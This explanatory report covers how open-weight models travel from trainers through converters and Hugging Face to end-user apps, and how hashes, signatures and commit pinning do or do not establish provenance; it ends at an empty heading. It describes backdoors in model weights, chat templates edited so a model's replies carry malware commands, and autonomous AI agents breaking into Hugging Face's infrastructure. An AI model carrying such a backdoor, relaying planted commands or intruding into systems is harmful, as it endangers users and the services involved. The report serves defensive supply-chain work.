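# Provenance and auditability of open-weight models from Hugging Face in end-user products

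## How an open-weight model reaches a user's device

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Even a small language model has several billion of them, stored in one or more large files. Anyone with those files and a program to load them can run the model on a laptop without sending any text to the company that trained it. Many applications now run models this way, and many of them download the files from Hugging Face, a website where people publish models.

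Provenance is the record of where a file came from and how people produced it. Auditability is how well an outsider can check that record and the file's behaviour. Both are harder to get in a finished product, because the user usually did not choose the model, and someone other than its trainer has often modified the file before it reaches the user.

A hypothetical note-taking app summarises notes on the user's own laptop. Its maker recommends a real file, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-4B, from bartowski's *Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF*, a repository (a versioned folder of files) on Hugging Face. Qwen3.5-4B is a small model for text and images from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. The account holder, bartowski, compressed the model using a scheme called Q4_K_M but did not train it.

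### The five parties

The trainer is the organisation that trained the model and released the original weights. Qwen's own repository for Qwen3.5-4B holds 9.34 GB of files. Everyone who builds on those files has to take the training on trust, because nobody can tell from the weights which texts the model was trained on or whether someone planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition.

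Qwen's original files are a nine-gigabyte download, which is large for an app that summarises meeting notes, and the app could not load them anyway. Its runtime, the program that loads the weights and produces output, is llama.cpp, which reads a different format. A converter is a person or organisation that turns the original weights into another format or precision and publishes the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how far outsiders can check such conversions, and they note that the converter is usually a third party. The example file was converted by bartowski using release b9222 of llama.cpp, which includes conversion tools as well as the runtime. Everyone who uses the file trusts that bartowski started from Qwen's real weights and only lowered their precision. The entry *Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF* in Mixpeek's model catalogue has a tag that marks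 the repository as a quantized version of Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B. The tag helps users find the original, but a dishonest converter could attach the same one.

The third party is the host, Hugging Face, which stores the repositories and delivers the files. The app's maker has to trust it to deliver the bytes that bartowski uploaded and to keep other people out of bartowski's account. Each commit to a repository has its own identifier, so a downloader can request a particular version instead of the newest.

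Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users in September 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave these figures when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed. The companies still aim to close it in the first half of 2027 and need clearance from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in October by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

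Huang promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. He also called Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data on the site, with more than 500 models, so Hugging Face would belong to a company whose models it distributes. It is hard to say how much that should worry the maker of a note-taking app, but the maker can easily record a model file's hash before a change of owner and use it afterward to check that the file is the same.

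The vendor makes the application that recommends or downloads the model. The vendor chooses the model from thousands, along with the runtime and its version, and configures settings such as the model's standing instructions and how much text it can take in at once. A user who presses the download button may never see the names Qwen or bartowski, and so trusts the vendor to have looked into both.

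The user comes last, supplying the device and the notes and depending on everyone earlier in the chain. But the model file is now on the user's own disk, where the user can examine or replace it, which isn't possible with a model that runs on a company's servers.

Real chains are often more complicated than this one. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, republishes *Qwen3-4B-GGUF* under its community account and credits Qwen with the model and bartowski with the conversion. Tin Nguyen Lab's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF (Q4_K_M)* adds a sixth party, a mirror that redistributes another converter's file of a larger sister model and states that it neither trained nor quantized the model. By contrast, Muniment produces *Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF* by converting the model itself for its own products, so the vendor and converter are the same party and the user has one fewer party to trust. Popular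 conversions also come from a fairly small group of publishers. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in the example file's format in August 2026, 198 fit Liu and Tsai's study, and these came from 61 publishers.

### What is in a download

People speak of downloading "the model" as if it were one thing. Qwen's repository contains these files, among others:

| File | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
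| model.safetensors, in two parts | 5.33 GB and 3.99 GB | The weights |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | 12.8 MB, 6.72 MB, 3.35 MB | The tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number |
| config.json | 3.16 kB | The configuration: the model's architecture and dimensions |
| chat_template.jinja | 7.76 kB | The chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives |
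| preprocessor_config.json, video_preprocessor_config.json | 390 and 385 bytes | Settings for preparing pictures and video |
| LICENSE | 11.5 kB | The terms of use |
| README.md | 77.7 kB | The model card, a description for human readers |

The weights take up almost all of the space. At two bytes per weight, 9.32 GB is about 4.7 billion weights. AtomicChat's *Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF* gives the same figure, although the model's name suggests four billion. The tokenizer and chat template are small but important. The wrong tokenizer turns the output into nonsense, and anyone who edits the chat template can insert an instruction into every conversation without changing the weights.

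Some repositories also include Python code that defines the model's architecture, and the loading program may run that code. Qwen's file list for this model includes no such code, though the chat template is a script.

Three file formats are common. Safetensors, the format of Qwen's weights, has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no executable code. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and many older models came in it. Loading a pickle file can run code its author put inside, so opening one from an unknown source is about as risky as running a program from that source. GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads, holds the quantized weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template in a single file.

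GGUF is convenient for vendors because they can offer a model as a single file. To make that file, the converter repacks everything the model needs, not only the weights, and can leave things out. For example, AtomicChat's version of Qwen3.5-4B omits the part of the model that handles images, so a note-taking app that used it could process text but not photographs of whiteboards.

### How quantization works

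Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller devices. Qwen's weights take 16 bits each. A 4-bit code can have only sixteen values, too few to cover the range of a model's weights accurately. The converter's program therefore divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block, which is the difference between the weights that neighboring codes represent. The runtime multiplies each code by its block's scale to recover the weight.

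Here are four made-up weights from a block with a scale of 0.06:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.06 | Stored code | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 6.83 | 7 | 0.42 |
| −0.17 | −2.83 | −3 | −0.18 |
| 0.08 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.06 |
| −0.35 | −5.83 | −6 | −0.36 |

Each reconstructed weight is off by 0.01 or 0.02, and the original values cannot be recovered. But each weight now takes only 4 bits plus its share of the scale. If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, the scale adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits instead of 16.

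The file sizes in ggml-org's *Qwen3-4B-GGUF*, a conversion of an older Qwen model of similar size, match the arithmetic. The 16-bit file is 8.05 GB, and the 8-bit file is 4.28 GB, or about 8.5 bits per weight. The Q4_K_M file is 2.5 GB, or about 5 bits per weight. This is more than 4.5 bits because the scheme stores most of the file at 4-bit precision but keeps some of the more sensitive arrays at higher precision.

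Q4_K_M is also more elaborate than the table shows. As Liu and Tsai explain, it groups the blocks into superblocks of 256 weights, packs two codes into each byte and stores a minimum for each block alongside the scale. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error rather than reading it directly off the weights, and the converter can set it to prioritize the weights that mattered most when the model processed a sample text.

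That search makes it harder to check the file later. With a scale of 0.07, the codes for the same four weights become 6, −2, 1 and −5. The recovered weights are nearly as good, but the bytes on disk are different. Two honest converters, or one converter on two computers, can therefore produce different files. If an outsider repeats the conversion and gets different bytes, that does not necessarily mean anyone cheated.

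### Hashes and signatures

A hash, or checksum, is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. Model files usually use SHA-256, which is written as 64 letters and digits whatever the file's size. Nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so the value can identify a file. Tin Nguyen Lab, for instance, lists its 9B file at 5,680,522,464 bytes with a SHA-256 value that begins 03b74727. A user whose copy gives a different value has a different file, but can't tell from the hash whether a broken download or an attacker caused the difference.

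Hugging Face's download library stores each file under its hash and each version of a repository under its commit, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. If a file doesn't change between versions, its hash stays the same and the library does not download it again.

A signature is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a key or account vouched for certain hashes. With an ordinary key pair, the signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. To sign a model, the signer lists the hashes of all the released files and signs the list. If someone alters a file afterwards, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. A valid signature does not show that the files were good when they were signed.

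### Four questions about one file

It is tempting to ask whether a model file is "verified" and leave it there. The word covers at least four questions:

1. Are these the intended bytes?
2. Who vouched for them?
3. Were they faithfully made from the original weights?
4. Does the model behave acceptably?

Suppose the note-taking app's maker has recorded `<SHA-256 of the Q4_K_M file, from bartowski's repository>`, and the app computes the same value after the download. The match shows that the app received the file the maker intended, and that it wasn't corrupted or replaced in transit. The values would also match if the maker had copied the hash from an impostor's repository with a similar name, so the check doesn't establish who published the file.

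Suppose bartowski had signed that hash and the signature checked out. That would rule out the impostor, provided the maker knows which key is bartowski's. But bartowski could still have altered the weights during conversion, or someone could have broken into bartowski's computer and altered them. Liu and Tsai point out that any dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. A signature from Qwen would not settle the matter either, because it would cover the safetensors files, which the app never loads.

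To find out whether the file really comes from Qwen's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. An exact match shows that the converter didn't tamper with the model and that the app has a faithful 4-bit version of whatever weights bartowski's conversion started from, including any faults in them. Liu and Tsai point out that if the original weights are malicious, a faithful conversion preserves the malicious behavior and the comparison still succeeds.

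People can learn how the model behaves only by studying the model itself, most simply by running it. Good test results don't answer the other questions, though. A vendor who tries the app on a thousand notes and likes every summary still doesn't know whose file it is, and the test would miss a backdoor unless one of the notes happened to contain the trigger.

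## Naming and downloading one exact version of a model

A model's name is enough to find the model, but downloading by name may not return the same file each time. The publisher can replace the file without changing the name, and in some circumstances someone else can take over the name. An app that has to give every user the same model needs a more exact address, which Hugging Face's repositories provide.

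### From a name to a commit

The note-taking app's maker starts with the name `bartowski/Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF`. The part before the slash gives the account, and the part after it gives the model. No two accounts can have the same name at the same time.

The model's name refers to a repository managed with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Each time a publisher adds, edits or deletes files, Git records a commit. It computes a 40-character identifier for the commit from the files, the message and date, and the previous commit's identifier. Changing any of these changes the identifier. A publisher can add commits and discard old ones, but can't make an existing identifier refer to different files.

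Because 40-character identifiers are hard to remember, Git also has branches and tags. A branch is a name that moves to the newest commit whenever the publisher makes one, and the default branch is usually called main. A tag is a name that normally stays on one commit, for example to mark a release. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* shows a dataset whose main branch points to a commit beginning 18edc159 and whose tag v1.0 points to one beginning c37a8cd1. It also describes functions for deleting branches and tags, so a publisher can move a tag by deleting it and creating another with the same name on a different commit.

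Someone without permission to change a repository can still open a pull request, and Hugging Face keeps the proposed files in that same repository under a name such as `refs/pr/1`. The download tool will fetch them from there, so a file can come from an address that begins with "bartowski" even though a stranger uploaded it and bartowski never accepted it. The app's maker should therefore take the commit from the history of the main branch.

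After choosing a commit, the downloader can list its files. The dry-run option in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* prints their names and sizes without downloading anything. For GPT-2, an old and small language model, it lists 26 files totaling 5.6 GB, even though the weights in one format take only 548 MB, because the repository holds the same weights in formats for several programs. Repositories of GGUF files often hold a separate file for each level of precision, so the app's maker names the single file that the app needs.

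### How Hugging Face stores large files

Git was designed for source code and works poorly with files of several gigabytes. Copying a Git repository normally downloads its entire history, including every old version of every file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, the site therefore keeps large files in separate storage and leaves a small text file, called a pointer, in the repository. The pointer contains the large file's SHA-256 value and size in bytes.

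A commit determines the exact weights, although it contains only a pointer to them. Git computes the commit's identifier from files that include this pointer. If bartowski uploads a different Q4_K_M file, the SHA-256 value in the pointer changes, so the new version gets a new commit.

Hugging Face originally used Git LFS (Large File Storage) for both the pointers and the storage. Git LFS stores the whole file again whenever any part of it changes, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) points out. In August 2024 Hugging Face bought the startup XetHub to replace Git LFS. The new system, Xet, cuts files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores only the chunks it doesn't already have, according to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*. The contents of the file determine where the cuts fall, so inserting a few bytes near the beginning doesn't change all the later chunks.

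A GGUF file contains both the chat template and the weights. A publisher who corrects one line of the template in a 2.5 GB file has to upload only a few chunks, but the SHA-256 hash of the whole file still changes, so a vendor can't tell from the hash whether the edit was trivial.

Xet pointers keep the fields of the old pointers and add a "Xet backed hash", which locates the file in the new storage. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* lists this hash separately from the SHA256 hash. The app's maker should copy the one marked SHA256, because ordinary checksum programs compute that value from a downloaded file.

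Apps with an older download library can still get files from Xet storage through a bridge described in Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet*. Hugging Face redirects these downloads from its main web address to another one, so an office firewall that permits only the main address could block them.

### The copy on the user's disk

Hugging Face's Python library saves downloads in a cache, a folder that several programs can share. The cache gives each repository its own folder with three subfolders:

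- `refs` records which commit each branch or tag pointed to at the last download. The file `refs/main`, for instance, contains a commit identifier and nothing else.
- `blobs` holds the actual files. The name of each one is its hash.
- `snapshots` has a folder for each downloaded commit, in which the files appear under their normal names. These are links to the blobs and take up almost no space.

In an example from Hugging Face, the cache holds two commits of one model. The README differs between them but the 321 MB weights file does not, so the cache stores two README blobs and one weights blob. The weights blob has a 64-character name, the length of a SHA-256 value, while the README blobs have 40-character names, the length of the identifiers Git gives to small files.

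On Windows the library can create the links only if the user has turned on Developer Mode or runs Python as an administrator. Otherwise it puts the files directly into the snapshot folders. The user then can't get a file's hash from its name, and may download the same weights again for each commit.

Of all the identifiers along this route, only two are permanent:

| Identifier | In the example | Can it come to mean a different file? |
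|---|---|---|
| Account | `bartowski` | Yes, if the account disappears and someone else registers the name |
| Model | `Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF` | Yes, if the owner deletes the repository and creates another with the same name |
| Branch | `main` | Yes, whenever the publisher makes a commit |
| Tag | `<tag, if the publisher has made one>` | Yes, if the publisher deletes it and creates it again elsewhere |
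| File name | `<name of the Q4_K_M file>` | Yes, if the publisher uploads a new file under the old name |
| Commit | `<commit identifier, from the repository>` | No |
| File hash | `<SHA-256 of the Q4_K_M file, from the repository>` | No |

### The same download with and without a pin

Pinning a download means naming the commit. Without a pin, the note-taking app's call looks like this:

```python
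hf_hub_download(
    repo_id="bartowski/Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF",
    filename="<name of the Q4_K_M file>",
)
```

The pinned call has one more line:

```python
hf_hub_download(
    repo_id="bartowski/Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF",
    filename="<name of the Q4_K_M file>",
    revision="<commit identifier, from the repository>",
)
```

On the day the maker writes the code, both calls return the same file. They differ once bartowski edits the repository.

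Suppose bartowski corrects a typo in the README, which creates a new commit and moves `main` to it. The next time the unpinned app makes its call, the library writes the new identifier into `refs/main` and reuses the model file already in the cache. The pinned app still requests the old commit and gets the same file, so users of either app notice no change.

Suppose bartowski replaces the Q4_K_M file with a new conversion under the same name. People who install the unpinned app afterward get the new file, and existing users get it whenever the app next makes the call. Two people with the same version of the app may then be running different models. If one of them reports a bad summary, the maker can't tell from the app's version number which file produced it. Every user of the pinned app still has the file the maker tested.

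If bartowski instead renames the file, the unpinned call fails because main no longer contains a file with the old name. The pinned call still works because the old commit still contains the file under that name.

Bandit, a program that searches Python code for common security mistakes, has a rule called *B615* that flags the first call and allows the second. It also flags calls that name main, a version tag or a pull request, because an attacker with access to the repository could make any of these names point to malicious files. The check is easy to add to a project, but it covers only Python and can't detect whether anyone looked at the commit before pinning it.

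An application can also find the commit itself. Mesh LLM's *model-hf*, a component of an application for running models, looks up the commit that a branch or tag points to and downloads the files from that commit. It can also recover the repository, commit and file name from a cached file's path, so the application can display all three, where many programs show only the name of the GGUF file. Users can then see which version they have, but they may not all have the same one, because someone who installs the application a month later may get a later commit.

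### When someone else takes over a name

A pin also helps when an account name gets a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then create a repository with the same model name, and every program that downloads the model by name alone will get the new owner's files.

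If the old owner deleted the account without moving its models, downloads fail with a "not found" error (code 404) until someone re-registers the name, so developers may notice. A takeover is harder to spot if the owner first moved the models to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one (code 307) and downloads continue to work. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and requests go to the attacker's model instead, without any failed downloads in between.

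Such moves are ordinary. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* lets people transfer a repository from their own account to an organisation they belong to, or between organisations where they have the necessary rights. Someone who converts models as a hobby and later turns that into a company might well do this and then close the personal account.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI offered some models marked as verified by Google, although their authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed their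 code afterward. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that refer to model names anyone could claim. Some of these names were default settings, which users would have no reason to look at. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed and advised developers to pin models to a commit, keep their own copies, and search their code for names that have become available.

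The note-taking app is less exposed than the cloud services were, because llama.cpp doesn't run Python code from the repository. An impostor who took over the name could still supply different weights or a different chat template. The unpinned app would download them, but the pinned app would request a commit that the new repository doesn't have, so the download would fail. If the impostor uploaded a copy of the original history to avoid that failure, the pinned app would download the original file.

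### Look-alike accounts and inflated popularity

Pinning a version does not help a vendor who chose the wrong repository. Attackers register names that resemble those of well-known organisations. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* calls this practice namesquatting, and it was already common on sites for sharing software packages.

In a May 2026 case, someone published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor copied the model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script included in the repository. The script fetched its first command with a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. On Windows, it downloaded a program that stole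 passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

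Some of the same accounts followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories in April with nearly identical malicious code. Five had "GGUF" in their names, and two of those were presented as versions of Qwen3.6-35B. Someone searching for a quantized Qwen model could easily have come across one.

Pinning would not have made the fake Privacy Filter harmless, even if its first commit had looked clean. Its script fetched instructions from a public website, so the attacker could change what the script did without touching the repository. Pinning keeps the repository's files unchanged but doesn't control what code in those files downloads later, which is one reason to prefer models that come without code.

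The security company Pluto Security found a similar campaign in the autumn. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports that 31 repositories from seven accounts posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The campaign targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If they allowed a repository's Python code to run, it started before any model loaded. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no working model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. By 28 October, it had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had not flagged the repository.

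Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection, and Pluto's researchers warn against equating the two. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. The campaign continued after the accounts were removed, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case, in November, in which an account that had published a fake Llama model came back under a new name about five hours later. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day.

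Downloads and likes are therefore weak evidence about a publisher, especially when they have accumulated in a few hours. Links from an established company to the publisher are more useful. The fake Privacy Filter linked to OpenAI, which anyone can do. A link from OpenAI's own website to the repository would have been better evidence, because the impostor couldn't have put it there. LM Studio's repositories provide similar evidence for bartowski by crediting the account with conversions. These credits don't prove that any particular file is good, but they show that an established company has relied on the account.

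### What pinning costs

A pinned app doesn't get improvements automatically. Suppose bartowski repairs a faulty conversion, or Qwen corrects the chat template and bartowski makes a new file from it. An unpinned app gets the new file the next time it checks, but users of a pinned app keep the fault until the maker chooses a new commit and delivers it to them. A maker who pins a model and then forgets about it may be worse off than one who never pinned it, at least if the publisher is honest and careful.

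The remedy is to check regularly whether the file on main still has the recorded hash. Comparing commits instead would raise an alarm at every README edit. When the hash changes, the maker has to download and examine the new file. Hugging Face's *Stop Abusing Git for ML Data* notes that Git's own comparison shows only that a large file has changed.

Pinning a model to one version can also preserve malware. In November 2026, the user of the Mir2k account changed the chat template in GGUF files that already had a Windows trojan hidden at the end, so that the model's replies would include a command to unpack and run it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found the files in a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies downloaded before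 26 November contain the trojan but not the altered template. An app pinned to an earlier commit would not have received the command, but its model file would still have contained the trojan.

The other drawback is that a pinned file can disappear. If the owner deletes the repository or makes it private, everyone else gets a "not found" error, even with the right commit identifier. If the owner restricts access to approved users, the app needs an access token, which a note-taking app for the general public probably doesn't have. An owner can also delete old versions to save space, which breaks pins to them. An unpinned app would still work, since it downloads only the latest version.

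Hugging Face itself sometimes removes models. In November it took down one that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face is unlikely to remove a small general-purpose Qwen model, but the risk is greater for a vendor who recommends an "uncensored" variant.

People who have already downloaded the model can keep using it, because the library doesn't delete cached files when the original disappears. The loss affects new users and anyone who gets a new laptop.

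### Keeping a mirror

The app's maker can guard against this by keeping a mirror, a second copy of the file in a place the maker controls. The simplest way is to duplicate the repository to the maker's own Hugging Face account. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that duplicating a model repository squashes its history into one commit. The original commit identifier doesn't work on the copy, so the maker has to pin the copy's own commit. The maker should also record the original commit, because the copy no longer shows where in bartowski's history the file came from. The file's SHA-256 value stays the same, and anyone can use it to confirm that the copy matches bartowski's file.

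A copy on Hugging Face stays available if bartowski deletes the original, but not if Hugging Face has an outage or removes both. Stokel-Walker also mentions that AI agents hacked the platform earlier in 2026. A copy on the maker's own server avoids depending on Hugging Face but costs more. If the file is about 2.5 GB, like the Q4_K_M version of the older Qwen3-4B, 10,000 new users would download about 25 TB. The licence must also allow redistribution, and the maker should include the licence text with the file.

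As a reasonable compromise, the app can try the pinned commit on Hugging Face first and use the mirror only if that fails. In either case, it accepts the file only if its hash matches the recorded value. The maker then pays nothing for most of the traffic, and someone who breaks into the mirror can't substitute another file unnoticed.

Anyone who keeps a mirror also has to track removals. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories from Düzgün's scan by 29 November. A copy of one file was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. The copy had a different name, `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`, but Cornelißen recognised it without downloading the model because its listed SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file. The maker of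 the note-taking app can similarly compare the hashes of its mirrored files with those in published malware reports.

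## What checksums and signatures prove

In a hash check, the app computes the hash of the file it has just downloaded and compares it with an expected hash from another source. What the check proves depends mostly on that source. A signature doesn't change the comparison, but it lets the app find out who supplied the expected hash.

### How the comparison works

SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes. It combines a fixed 256-bit starting value with the first block to get a new 256-bit value, combines that with the second block, and continues to the end of the file. The last value is the hash. A 2.5 GB file takes about 39 million of these steps. Because each step uses the previous result, a change to a single byte affects every later value, including the hash.

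In Python, the note-taking app's check might look like this:

```python
with open(model_path, "rb") as f:
    actual = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()

if actual != EXPECTED_SHA256:
    raise ValueError("This is not the file the app expects")
```

To get a different file past this check, an attacker needs one with the same hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a study of how to authenticate models as they load, describes two properties that make this hard. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance) or two different inputs that produce the same hash (collision resistance).

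There are 2^256 possible SHA-256 values, so someone trying random files would need about 2^256 attempts to match the hash of bartowski's existing file. Finding any two files with the same hash takes only about 2^128 attempts, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. At a billion billion attempts a second, even this easier search would take about 11 trillion years.

Two files with the same hash would be useful only to someone who makes both. A dishonest publisher could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, let everyone test the harmless one, and then replace it with the other. Nobody can make such a pair with SHA-256, but in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function.

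Git identifies commits and small files by 40-character SHA-1 values. A method published in 2017 can produce two different files with the same SHA-1 value. Git now checks for files made this way, so the practical risk is small, but SHA-1's weakness is a reason to record a model's SHA-256 value as well as its commit.

### Checking a download with `hf cache verify`

Hugging Face's command-line tool can compare files on a user's disk with the hashes listed on the site. For the example model, the command is:

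```
hf cache verify bartowski/Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF --revision <commit identifier, from the repository>
```

According to Hugging Face's code, the command finds the cached folder for that version and lists its files. It then fetches Hugging Face's file list for the same version, which includes the expected hashes, and compares the two. If a file doesn't match, the command prints both hashes and exits with an error code, so a script can stop there. If everything matches, it prints the number of files checked and "All checksums match."

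Some of the options matter for an app like this one:

- `--revision` accepts a branch, a tag, a pull request or a commit. One of the examples in the documentation from Hugging Face checks a pull request, and a match there only shows that the user has the same file as whoever opened it. Without this option the command uses main.
- `--local-dir` checks an ordinary folder instead of the cache, which helps if the app stores its model elsewhere.
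- `--fail-on-missing-files` treats missing files as errors. The app downloads one file from a repository that holds many, so this option would always report a failure. Without it, the command only warns.
- `--fail-on-extra-files` does the same for files that are on the disk but not in the repository. It is worth using on a folder that should contain only the publisher's files, because by default a script that someone has added to the folder causes only a warning.

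The command is good at finding files that are damaged or that another program on the laptop has changed. Users can run it without the vendor's help. But the model and the expected hash both come from Hugging Face, so if someone changed both there, the command would still report a match. It also needs a connection to Hugging Face, and the repository must still exist.

### Where the expected hash comes from

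The app's maker can avoid this dependence by putting the expected hash in the app. Programs can request the hashes that Hugging Face lists for large files. For example, Docs.rs' *hf-fetch-model 0.9.7*, the source code of an independent download tool, contains a request that returns the size and SHA-256 hash of each large file in a repository. It is safer to compute the hash from the copy that passed the app's tests and use the listed value only as a cross-check. The hash in the app then identifies the file the maker tested, even if Hugging Face listed a different hash.

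A publisher's signature is a third source. The table shows what each source would detect if the app runs the check after every download and, for signatures, the maker has recorded whose signature to expect.

| What went wrong | Hash from Hugging Face at download time | Hash recorded in the app | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer corrupted the file | Detected | Detected | Detected |
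| Someone altered the file on a mirror | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone took control of the host | Missed if the intruder also changed the listed hash | Detected if the change came after the maker recorded the hash | Detected, unless the host can sign for its publishers |
| Someone stole the publisher's account | Missed | Detected if the change came after the maker recorded the hash | Detected, unless the stolen login can also sign |
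| The publisher is dishonest | Missed | Detected only if the publisher swapped the file later | Missed |

The mirror row applies only if the app gets the hash from Hugging Face and the file from the mirror. If the app takes both from the mirror, whoever alters the file can alter the hash too.

A recorded hash can reveal only changes made after the maker recorded it. Suppose the maker downloads the file, tests it and records its hash on 1 March. In April someone steals bartowski's account and uploads a file with an altered chat template. The app refuses the new file, and the maker learns about the change from the first error report. If the theft and upload had happened in February instead, the maker would have recorded the hash of the attacker's file, and the app would accept that file for every user.

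The maker can reduce this risk by choosing a file that has been public for some months and comparing it with a copy someone else downloaded earlier. If the publisher was dishonest from the start, no hash comparison can detect it, because the file has never changed.

The recorded hash also has to reach the user unaltered. Someone who can alter the app in transit can replace the hash, but wouldn't need to, since altering the app already gives them access to the notes.

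Gan and Ghodsi also consider attackers who change a model after it has reached the user's disk. A check at download time misses this, so they recommend checking before every use. They found that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. They made hashing up to 269 times faster by moving it to the graphics card.

The note-taking app's file is smaller than GPT2-XL at full precision, but few people want to wait even a few seconds each time they open their notes. A reasonable compromise is to check the file after each download, whenever its size or modification date changes, and whenever the user asks. An attacker can forge a modification date, but one with that much access to the laptop could probably alter the app too.

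### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The compromised host in the table is a realistic case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production infrastructure. The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (demo apps hosted on the site). It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. At the time, it was still assessing whether the intruder had accessed partner or customer data.

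There is no particular reason to doubt the finding about public models. The company reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions and brought in outside forensic specialists. But outsiders can't repeat that investigation, so a vendor who relies on it is trusting the company's account of a break-in to its own systems.

A vendor who had recorded a model's hash before July could check that model independently. The maker of the note-taking app, for example, could download the file again from the pinned commit, compute its SHA-256 hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the hashes matched, Hugging Face was delivering the same file as before the intrusion. If they didn't, the maker would know within minutes that something was wrong with the file and could stop new downloads.

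`hf cache verify` would have been less useful for this purpose because it fetches the expected hashes from Hugging Face, and an intruder who could alter a stored model might also have been able to alter its listed hash. A hash that the vendor copied from the site after the intrusion would have had the same weakness.

A vendor without an old record of a model's hash might still have been able to recover one. It could recompute the hash from a copy of the model on any computer that downloaded it before the intrusion. It could also use an old copy of the repository's Git history, which contains the SHA-256 value of each large file and takes up little space without the files themselves. A match would not show whether other models on the site had changed, but most vendors recommend only a few and can check them all.

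Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Someone with a publisher's token can upload a file through the normal process much later, which is a good reason for the app to check every download, not only those from around the time of an incident.

### How model signing works

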